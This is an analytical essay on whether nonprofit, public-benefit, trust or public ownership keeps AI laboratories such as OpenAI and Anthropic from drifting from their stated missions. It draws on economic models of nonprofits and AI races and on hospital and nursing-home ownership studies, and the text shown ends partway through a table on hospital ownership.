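# Nonprofit and public ownership as a safeguard against mission drift in AI research

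## Who can own an AI laboratory, and what mission drift means

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's decisions or resources away from its stated purpose, whether or not the wording of that purpose changes. Writers on charities and social enterprises have long used the term. Mission drift matters in artificial intelligence because some of the organisations that build the most capable models promise in writing to serve humanity, then need so much money, computing power and skilled staff that most of those able to supply them have other aims. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit with such a promise. Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and makes the Claude models, wrote a similar promise into its corporate charter.

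Nonprofit ownership and public ownership are two proposed safeguards against mission drift. Both rest on the idea that a laboratory is more likely to keep to its purpose if nobody who controls it can get richer by departing from that purpose. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own governance, gives an economic reason to care who controls a company. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over terms. The general public can't, so it has no way to charge the company for the risks it imposes on them. The greater the potential harm to outsiders, the less the public can expect from directors who answer only to investors.

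### The legal forms

A company's owner normally has two rights that can be legally separated. A control right is a legal power to make decisions, such as choosing directors. The residual claim is the right to whatever value is left after the company has paid everyone with a fixed or capped claim.

In an ordinary company, the stockholders hold both control and the right to the surplus. They elect the directors, can remove them, and alone can sue them for neglecting their duties. They receive the surplus as dividends or through a higher share price. If the company also advertises a social purpose, nobody can enforce it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) point out in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that directors have some room to weigh social risks, but in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the norm is that stockholders' returns come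 first.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but must use it for its purpose. It may not pay the surplus out to owners or insiders, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. The board usually picks its own successors, and no stockholders can vote it out or sue it, so in the United States enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider this a real weakness because a board that misunderstands its mission can stay in place indefinitely. A nonprofit also has no shares to sell, which is a serious handicap in AI because the business needs so much capital so quickly.

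OpenAI tried to get around that handicap in 2019 by creating a capped-profit company. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. As with any nonprofit, enforcement was chiefly up to the attorney general.

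A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Stockholders still choose the directors and get the surplus; only the directors' duty changes. Outsiders cannot enforce that duty. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2018), directors owe nothing to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue over the balancing only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, according to Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*. If a company were worth $2 trillion, stockholders would need $40 billion in shares to sue if it were unlisted, but only $2 million if it were listed.

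A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds property for an aim instead of for named people. Anthropic's trust is designed to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who elect their own successors. It holds Class T stock, which lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's directors but gives it no right to money; the surplus goes to the other stockholders. Purpose trusts are generally difficult to enforce because they have no beneficiary who can go to court, so the founding document or a statute has to name someone who can.

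States set up and fund a treaty organisation under an international agreement. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model. Member governments send delegates to a council that appoints the management, and no private owner has a claim on any surplus. National courts generally have no jurisdiction over such a body. A member state that thinks the organisation has drifted from its purpose can argue, vote or stop paying.

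The frontier laboratories, which train models at or near the highest current capability, are all companies of some kind. No treaty organisation runs one. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed on the stock market in June 2026. Anthropic listed in November at a market value of about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). OpenAI remains private. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace any of them at any time.

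| Laboratory, late 2026 | Form | Who chooses the directors | Who gets the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation | Stockholders (October 2025: Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47%) |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC with a purpose trust | The trust, for a majority of seats; stockholders for the rest, with 50.1% of votes in the co-founders' hands | Stockholders |
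| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's stockholders, with about half the votes in its two founders' hands | Alphabet's stockholders |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Unit of an ordinary listed company | Stockholders, with most votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | Stockholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's stockholders | SpaceX's stockholders |
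| DeepSeek (China), Mistral (France) | Private companies | Founders and investors | Founders and investors |
| Allen Institute for AI, LawZero | Nonprofits | Their own boards | Nobody; it stays with the purpose |
| Apertus (a Swiss open model) | Project of public universities and a public computing centre | The universities' public governing bodies | Nobody; it stays with the institutions |

Founders control some of the conventional companies that own AI laboratories. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders combined. The realistic alternative to a board of trustees is therefore often a founder, whose concern for the share price may vary.

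### What counts as drift

OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 is a good test of the definition because it changed who holds the residual claim but kept the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under the 2019 rules, the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps. Since the restructuring, all stockholders share any gain in proportion to their holdings. The Foundation holds 26 percent, plus a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

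OpenAI argued that it needed a structure that could raise capital and keep talented people, so the change may have been one of strategy rather than drift. In an openly argued change of strategy, an organization keeps its purpose and explains why new means will serve it better, giving reasons that outsiders can check and that could turn out to be wrong. A drifting organization can offer the same kind of explanation, so an observer often can't tell the two apart from a single decision. A series of decisions is more informative. If every revision over ten years happens to suit investors, the stated arguments probably had little influence on the decisions.

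Incompetence also differs from mission drift. A laboratory that spends its whole safety budget on worthless research has served its purpose badly but has not abandoned it. The distinction matters because a change of ownership can correct bad incentives but not incompetence, and protecting an incompetent board from removal may well make its performance worse.

Some stated purposes are too vague to violate. Anthropic's charter commits the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the "long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors could use those words to defend releasing a powerful model early because it would cure diseases, or holding it back because it might help someone make a weapon. Evidence of drift therefore has to come from narrower commitments that outsiders can check, such as a cap on returns or a rule about when to stop a release.

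### Where the pressure comes from

Computing is the largest cost. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites unnamed sources of the news site The Information. Some of OpenAI's funding comes from companies that sell computing. Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026 and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By November investors were warier, and OpenAI cut the target for its next round from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion.

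Anthropic's obligations run longer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's reading of the company's prospectus. It says Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, against $4.6 billion in revenue, and has cloud agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Google's share is $111 billion and Amazon's is $110 billion. Mowshowitz's own total for all computing commitments is roughly $800 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future computing and infrastructure leases alone. Even the $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, so the company has to keep selling to meet its commitments.

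Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, Mowshowitz notes, and in a narrow sense that settles the question of control. It does not remove resource dependence, the influence a supplier has over an organisation that cannot do without what it supplies. Cash reduces that influence. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and received roughly $79 billion more from its listing. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the money strengthened the company's resolve and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The argument has some merit, since a laboratory with enough cash to cover several years of payments can afford a pause that a poorer one can't. But the listing also brought in new stockholders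 who bought shares expecting growth.

Staff are a second source of pressure, because many of them own shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of Anthropic's co-founders holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Employees with equity lose money when a board chooses caution, and they can leave for a rival. Equity also puts pressure on nonprofits. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, while its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The nondistribution constraint stops the Foundation's directors from taking any of this money for themselves, but not from wanting the Foundation to be rich.

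The third comes from rivals. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe that one laboratory's caution does little good if its competitors don't slow down, and that investors and engineers may move to whoever goes faster. In September 2026 Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus a month later, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if they do too. That might be sound strategy, but it means that part of Anthropic's conduct depends on companies its trustees have no say over.

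### Four questions for each case

An account of who can say no at an AI laboratory has to name a person or body and a particular decision. At OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), though the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, but the powers described in the prospectus do not let it dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in the prospectus on who makes the final decision about releasing a dangerous model.

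*Can that person be replaced, or the rule amended?* A veto offers little protection if the people it constrains can remove its holder. In the trust's original design, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic wanted a way to fix the trust because it was an experiment that might go wrong. Any such provision could also be used to remove the safeguard, but without one, nobody could correct the design's mistakes.

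Cloud providers, investors, employees and, for public bodies, the governments that fund them can influence a laboratory without a vote, because they can withdraw resources it needs. OpenAI's board had the undisputed legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure.

Stockholders above the threshold can sue a PBC, while the power to sue a nonprofit rests chiefly with the attorney general. The purpose names "humanity" as the beneficiary, but that doesn't give members of the public the right to sue in either case. Suing also requires knowing what happened, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well these companies are governed because the companies have to publish so little.

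### What "reliably prevents" would require

A safeguard is tested only when a laboratory's purpose conflicts with its financial interests. Anthropic writes that most of its daily decisions involve no such conflict and that it expects the trust to deal mainly with extreme events. Years without a conflict are therefore weak evidence that a trust works.

Suppose a good safeguard holds in nine out of ten real conflicts, and a useless one holds in half. A single success is then only 1.8 times as likely under the good safeguard (0.9 against 0.5), so it is weak evidence that a safeguard works. A single failure is five times as likely under the useless one (0.5 against 0.1), which is stronger evidence but not enough to overturn strong prior reasons to think that this form of ownership works. Even the good safeguard has only about a 35 percent chance of holding through ten conflicts in a row, if they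 are independent, and a single failure is enough to make an irreversible change, such as conversion to for-profit ownership.

Counting successes and failures also isn't enough without a comparison. Founders who choose a nonprofit form tend to care about the purpose already, so their laboratories might have behaved well under any form. Likewise, a nonprofit that drifted might have drifted sooner or further as an ordinary company. Showing that a form is reliable would require many organisations, repeated conflicts, and similar organisations under other owners facing the same temptations. AI has only a handful of laboratories and about a decade of history. There are thousands of nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals and nursing homes, which provide much more data, but their situation is less similar to that of AI laboratories.

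## What economic theory predicts about nonprofit owners and competition

There are few AI laboratories to compare, so it is useful to consider the theory of why a nonprofit might keep its promises better than a company would. Economists have had such a theory for more than forty years, but the conditions it depends on, which hold for a nursery or a charity, hold only partly for an AI laboratory.

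### Contract failure

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofit status partly makes up for what he called contract failure, in which buyers can't write and enforce a contract for the quality they want. For example, parents who pay a nursery in advance can't tell whether it will later replace a trained teacher with a cheaper one, and a court would struggle to decide whether the new teacher was worse. An owner who keeps the savings has a reason to make the switch. Nonprofit managers have less reason, because the nondistribution constraint, a ban on paying out profit, stops them from keeping the savings, so parents can trust them more.

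*A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) says that OpenAI's 2024 plan to move to a for-profit structure renewed interest in why any operating businesses become nonprofits. Contract failure is still the leading economic theory of why they do, according to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*.

The theory fits donors better than customers, because a donor receives nothing she could inspect. Hansmann himself held that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits funded by sales, such as nursing homes and summer camps, than for those funded by gifts. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further and argues that contract failure explains only the nonprofits that serve donors. OpenAI's early donors were in the position Hansmann described. A ChatGPT subscriber can judge the answers and switch to Claude if they are poor, but she can't see how carefully OpenAI tested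 the model for dangerous abilities, and many of the people this affects aren't customers.

### What the ban on payouts does to quality

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned Hansmann's argument into a short model. An entrepreneur first decides whether to found a company or a nonprofit. She then sells a product at an agreed price and chooses its quality, which no court can verify, after she has been paid. Lower quality costs less and leaves a bigger surplus. In a company she takes the surplus as income, but in a nonprofit she can spend it only on perquisites, such as better offices or shorter hours, which she values less than cash. The value she places on a dollar of surplus, d, is therefore 1 in a company and below 1 in a nonprofit. Cutting quality also damages her reputation or troubles her because she cares about the customer, and b is this non-monetary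 loss per unit of quality cut.

Let c(q) be the cost of producing quality q, and c′(q) the marginal cost. The company's owner raises quality until c′(q) = b, and the nonprofit's founder until d·c′(q) = b. Suppose b = 2, d = 0.5 and c(q) = q²/2, so c′(q) = q. The company then delivers quality 2 and the nonprofit delivers quality 4, because a dollar saved is worth only fifty cents to the nonprofit's founder.

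In this example quality equals b divided by d, so the ban on payouts raises quality only if insiders already care about quality. If they care only about money and comfort, b is zero and the nonprofit's quality is as low as the company's.

Glaeser and Shleifer's model extends easily to a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, a case they don't discuss. Suppose the subsidiary's staff own shares. They then receive part of each dollar of surplus as wealth, which they value in full, and the rest as perquisites, which they value at fifty cents on the dollar.

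| Part of the surplus that reaches insiders as equity | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 |
| Half | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| Four fifths | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| All | 1 | 2 |

Once half the surplus is paid as equity, the nonprofit has lost two thirds of its advantage. The parent's directors may still own nothing. Glaeser and Shleifer recommend governing boards whose members have little use for perquisites, and Anthropic's financially disinterested trustees fit that description. But staff make most of the daily choices about how thoroughly to test a model, and if they hold shares, their d is close to 1. A cap on returns has a related weakness, because until investors reach the cap, they gain from additional profit just as ordinary shareholders would. A cap as high as OpenAI's could therefore have softened their incentives only after an enormous success.

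The model is less encouraging about the founder's choice of legal form. Buyers foresee that a nonprofit's quality will be higher and pay more for it. Suppose they pay 4 more per unit of quality. Going from quality 2 to quality 4 then brings in 8 more, costs 6 more, and spares the founder 4 in guilt or lost reputation, for a total gain of 6. But she can enjoy the nonprofit's surplus at only half its value, so she prefers the nonprofit if that surplus is below 12 and the company if it is above. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. A laboratory's founders could therefore sincerely choose the nonprofit form while they expect modest revenue and want to leave it once they expect a fortune, without any change in their characters.

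Founders are also more likely to choose the nonprofit form when buyers will pay more for quality. (The printed proposition reverses this result, but the proof in the appendix has it right.) If buyers in the example pay nothing extra for quality, the founder chooses the company at any level of surplus. Safety for outsiders is largely quality that buyers won't pay extra for, since the people it protects aren't paying. Anyone who founds a nonprofit laboratory to protect outsiders must therefore care about them unusually strongly. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's finding that, under their technical assumptions, founders with a higher b choose the nonprofit form.

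Nonprofit status does not commit a founder to anything if she can collect the money, convert the nonprofit into a company, and keep the surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer knew that American hospitals had converted and that some abuses had occurred, but they still judged nonprofit status a fairly credible commitment because the law restricted what a converted firm could do with the profits.

Existing wealth affects companies and nonprofits differently. In the model, a company's owner values the next dollar as much as the last one, so a gift or a large cash reserve leaves quality unchanged. That counts against Amodei's claim that the money from Anthropic's listing strengthened its resolve, although Glaeser and Shleifer allow that a very rich owner might eventually want less. Nonprofit insiders benefit through perquisites, which lose their appeal much sooner than money does. As a nonprofit gets richer,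 its insiders therefore care less about additional surplus, and quality rises. By this reasoning, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth ought to make its directors less concerned about gaining another billion dollars. However, directors with big plans for the foundation's grants may never feel it is rich enough, and the model doesn't include that motive.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects this approach. It argues that comparing a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a company manager's is a mistake, because each manager is choosing between cheating and honesty. Since shoddy work saves effort as well as money, both cheat, and prices fall until only the lowest quality is worth offering. On this view, buyers also can't use the nonprofit form to identify trustworthy providers, because untrustworthy and inefficient providers can adopt it at even lower cost than good ones.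 The objection is strong where b is close to zero, because halving a large gain from cheating still leaves a reason to cheat. It is weaker where insiders suffer from doing bad work, because the size of the gain then affects how far they go.

### When public ownership does better

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a contractor. In the model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which harms quality, or on improving quality. The contract is too vague to cover either, so the outcome depends on whose permission the manager needs.

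A private prison contractor can hire cheaper guards without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving, and the public suffers the damage. If he invents a better way to run the prison, he must negotiate with the government to be paid for it, and he gets half the value. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so their bargaining takes the damage from cost cutting into account. But he gets at most half of the net gain from any idea, and less if the government can hire somebody else to carry it out.

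Suppose that effort e saves c(e) and does damage h(e), and that each unit of effort costs the manager 1. A contractor ignores the damage, so he continues until c′(e) = 1. The socially optimal level of effort is lower, where c′(e) − h′(e) = 1. A public manager stops even earlier, where (λ/2)(c′(e) − h′(e)) = 1. Here λ is the share of the gain that the government can't get without him, which ranges from 0 if anyone could take over to 1 if he is irreplaceable.

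The comparison can go either way, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose effort e on cost cutting saves 20√e, effort i on quality adds 20√i, and the damage from cost cutting is a fixed share of the saving. The table gives the total benefit to society after subtracting the damage and the manager's effort.

| Damage as a share of the saving | Private contractor | Public manager, irreplaceable (λ = 1) | Public manager, half replaceable (λ = 0.5) |
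|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 155 | 136 | 79 |
| 50% | 75 | 94 | 55 |
| 90% | −5 | 76 | 44 |

Public ownership is clearly better when cost cutting does nearly as much harm as it saves. When the harm is half the savings, the better form of ownership depends on how replaceable the public manager is. Hart and colleagues' general result is similar: public ownership is definitely better if the damage from cost cutting is large and either quality improvements hardly matter or public employees have almost as much reason to make them as private employees do.

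AI meets the condition that cost cutting can do serious damage, but probably fails the condition that improvements matter little. Skipping a safety test could do far more harm than the money it saves. Hart and colleagues leave this case out for simplicity, and it would further favour public ownership. But AI safety also depends on new ideas, and a public laboratory that rarely has any would be a poor safeguard. The remaining factor is λ, which reflects how hard employees are to replace. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a government would find them hard to replace, which in Hart and colleagues' model gives them stronger incentives. They would get the benefit only if public pay rules let them bargain for it.

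Hart and colleagues first assume that a politician wants what society wants, then drop that assumption. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a private owner can afford a larger bribe than a public manager who could lose his job the next day, while a politician who rewards supporters with public jobs privatises too little. The model also defines "society" as the people whom the government represents, so a national AI laboratory could serve its own citizens faithfully and still endanger everyone else.

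### Pressure from people without a vote

The discussion so far has assumed that a laboratory's owners or managers decide what it does. The organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik thought this kind of account gave too much credit to formal authority. Their theory of resource dependence, set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that a supplier's influence grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it and the scarcity of alternatives. All three are high for AI computing power, at least for a laboratory with one cloud provider. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

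The chapter takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. For example, a shareholder in a clean company owns a share worth $100, and a bidder who plans to make the company dirty and more profitable offers her $110. She would give up $50 to prevent the harm, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But she is one of thousands of shareholders, and if there is a one in a thousand chance that her choice matters, preventing the harm is worth only five cents to her when she decides. She sells, and so do others like her. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and make the company dirty before a bidder can. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

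Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, for example through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same, but the chapter mainly argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay scarce engineers and cloud suppliers partly in equity. Ordinary employees and creditors usually prefer a stable company, because they lose if it fails but gain little if it succeeds, and holding equity reverses that preference. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for equity holders who also supply something essential, and their threat to leave can be more powerful than a shareholder's vote. OpenAI's staff sold shares in early 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before.

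A board can give way to its staff without being greedy or weak. Suppose its members care only about the mission and want to stop a release that they expect to do 10 units of harm. If they stop it, there is an even chance that the staff will leave and the laboratory will lose its future good work, which the board values at 40 units. Stopping the release would lose 20 units of good on average and prevent 10 units of harm, so the board lets it go ahead. If this happens repeatedly, the laboratory drifts from its mission even though its directors still care only about that mission.

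The evidence for superstakeholders is weaker than the argument for them. The chapter's central case is the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, and its account of what happened there is admittedly speculative. Staff who stood to lose a fortune may also have thought the board was wrong. The chapter's claim that traditional shareholders are a "virtually nonexistent threat" also assumed that laboratories were privately held, and Anthropic has since gone public. Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of the stockholder votes, which should keep out a hostile bidder, but staff can still watch the share price every day.

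The chapter's proposed remedies have weaknesses. A laboratory could give staff more shares if it meets safety targets, but someone has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from the mission would be a poor judge. These share awards also usually run for three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. A laboratory could instead borrow from investors who share its purpose and pay staff in cash. It could issue bonds that it needn't repay if it keeps its promises, or debt that turns into shares if it breaks them. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such investors.

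### A race between laboratories

Owners, suppliers and staff all put more pressure on an organisation when a rival is close. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works well with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

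Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams have the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival raises its expected payoff by s·e, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(e·n). If this value exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the result for μ = 1.

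| Number of teams | Safety at e = 0.2 | Safety at e = 0.5 | Safety at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose from carelessness. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80 percent. Safety rises in proportion to μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, until safety is complete.

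Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the danger. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, and 67 percent if each team knows only its own or if all teams know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has more reason to gamble. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

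This model doesn't explicitly include ownership, but ownership could affect e, a team's enmity towards its rivals. A public-spirited laboratory that dreads a rival's victory would then seem likely to cut safety further than one that only wants to make money. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so testing this requires solving their first case again for two teams with different enmity. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5 for both teams, both are completely safe. If one team's enmity rises to 1, its safety falls to about 0.68, and the other team's falls to about 0.78 even though its own enmity hasn't changed. The risk of disaster rises from zero to about 28 percent.

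It is less clear that a public-spirited laboratory has a high e, which would mean that it considers a rival's success nearly as bad as a disaster. A company in a winner-takes-all market may well see it that way, since either could bankrupt it and its owners can't lose more than they put in. A laboratory that counts the harm to everybody will fear a disaster more, which lowers e. If it values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −4, its e on the model's scale is 0.2, and if four others have the same values, all five are completely safe. But if it believes that the rival would use AI to oppress people, and values the rival's success at −3, e rises to 0.8 and safety falls to 0.25, hardly better than the company's 0.2.

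So the inference holds for a laboratory that distrusts its rivals nearly as much as it fears an accident. Founders who start a laboratory because they think others will handle AI badly are especially prone to this distrust, and so are governments that regard one another as enemies. An investor with large stakes in several laboratories might have a lower e than either, because it profits whichever of them wins.

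### What the models leave out

The model's race has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas real laboratories release one model after another and can learn from small accidents. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out, including uncertainty about safety levels and a race that unfolds over time. *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, includes a commenter's suggestion to add a government regulator and the point that a team may need some kinds of safety for its system to work at all. In that case, caution would put a team at less of a disadvantage than the model assumes.

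None of these models includes both owners and rivals. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a nonprofit spends more on quality than a company does, but no competitor takes its customers or engineers. The racing teams have no investors who could withdraw their money and no staff who could leave. When a careful laboratory does have rivals, it may fall behind if customers can't see the extra quality and won't pay for it. Its caution then protects the public only from its own products.

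The models also leave out drift itself, because the people in them never change. As a laboratory grows from fifty idealists to several thousand well-paid engineers, b may fall even if the charter and owner stay the same. In the earlier example, with d at 0.5, quality falls from 4 to 3 if b drops from 2 to 1.5.

These predictions are difficult to test because nonprofits are supposed to protect the kind of quality that no one can write into a contract or prove in court, and statisticians may be unable to measure it either. Glaeser and Shleifer suggested this as one reason some studies had trouble finding any difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals.

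## What studies of hospitals and nursing homes found

Health care is the best place to test these predictions because nonprofit, for-profit and public providers sell the same service, often in the same town. Few industries have such a mix. Nonprofits run most museums and universities, for example, but few industrial firms (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, 2024). Between 1988 and 2005, private nonprofits made up about 65 percent of general hospitals in American cities, for-profits 18 percent and government hospitals 17 percent, according to Horwitz and Nichols's *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007). Patients also resemble the parents in Hansmann's theory, since someone recovering from surgery can rarely tell whether the hospital skimped on her care.

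### The selection problem

Nobody assigns owners to hospitals at random, so a difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals may have nothing to do with ownership. Suppose a poor town has three nonprofit hospitals and one for-profit, and 20 percent of the patients at each can't pay. A rich town has one nonprofit and three for-profits, and 4 percent of the patients at each can't pay. On average, 16 percent of the nonprofits' patients can't pay, against 8 percent of the for-profits', even though nonprofits and for-profits in the same town have the same share of these patients.

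Horwitz and Nichols cite a 1994 study by Norton and Staiger, who found that for-profit hospitals gave about as much charity care as nonprofits in the same area but tended to locate where fewer people needed it. Public hospitals also get sicker patients, which makes their death rates look worse. Researchers can adjust for differences in patients' income, age and illness, but only where they have data. Studies of how different owners react to the same event, or of what happens to a hospital when its owner changes, are usually more convincing.

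### Comparing the quality of care

Comondore and colleagues (2009) pooled 82 studies of nursing homes and concluded that nonprofit homes gave better care (*A Methodological Quality Evaluation of Meta-Analyses on Nursing Home Research*). In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant measure favoured nonprofits, while only three studies favoured for-profits as consistently. According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, nonprofit homes had about 11 percent more or better-qualified staff and about 9 percent fewer pressure ulcers. They also used physical restraints less and had fewer failings at government inspections, but these differences could have been due to chance.

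Comondore and colleagues estimated that American residents would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every nursing home. This estimate assumes that ownership causes the whole difference, which studies of this kind can't establish. Price may explain some of the difference. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes*, looked at all 10,168 homes in Germany and found lower quality at for-profits in five of six categories, but for-profits also charged about 10 percent less. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts both differences. Hansmann's view that contract failure is weak in nursing homes may fit these findings less well.

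No single number summarises the results for hospitals. *Hospital ownership and quality of care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 31 studies of American hospitals and found that the pooled difference between types of owner depended on which studies were included. Many of the studies used data from the same hospitals, so together they provided much less evidence than 31 independent studies would have. Ownership was still associated with quality in several contexts. An earlier version of the review, covering 46 studies, traced most of the disagreement between studies to their methods of analysis. Because of the selection problem, findings on unprofitable kinds of care depended heavily on how researchers had adjusted for competition and regional differences.

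### One subsidy for three kinds of owner

In 1990 California created a subsidy for hospitals that treated many poor patients. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan 2000) compares how 397 hospitals responded to it. To qualify, a hospital had to devote at least 25 percent of its spending to uninsured patients and patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It then received a bonus of $240 to $1,052 for each day it treated a Medicaid patient. An average hospital just short of the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients.

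Nonprofit managers reacted at least as much as for-profit managers. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, nonprofit managers value money less because they can't keep it, so they should have reacted less. The table shows Duggan's estimates. Its third row measures the response of hospitals near or above the threshold relative to hospitals too far below it to benefit.

| | Nonprofit | For-profit | Public |
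|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on Medicaid, 1990 | 15.4% | 16.7% | 44.1% |
| Uninsured patients, 1990 | 6.2% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Extra Medicaid patients a year after the subsidy began | about 700 | about 540 | about −90 |
| Rise in net worth per $100 of subsidy | $85 | $100 | about zero |

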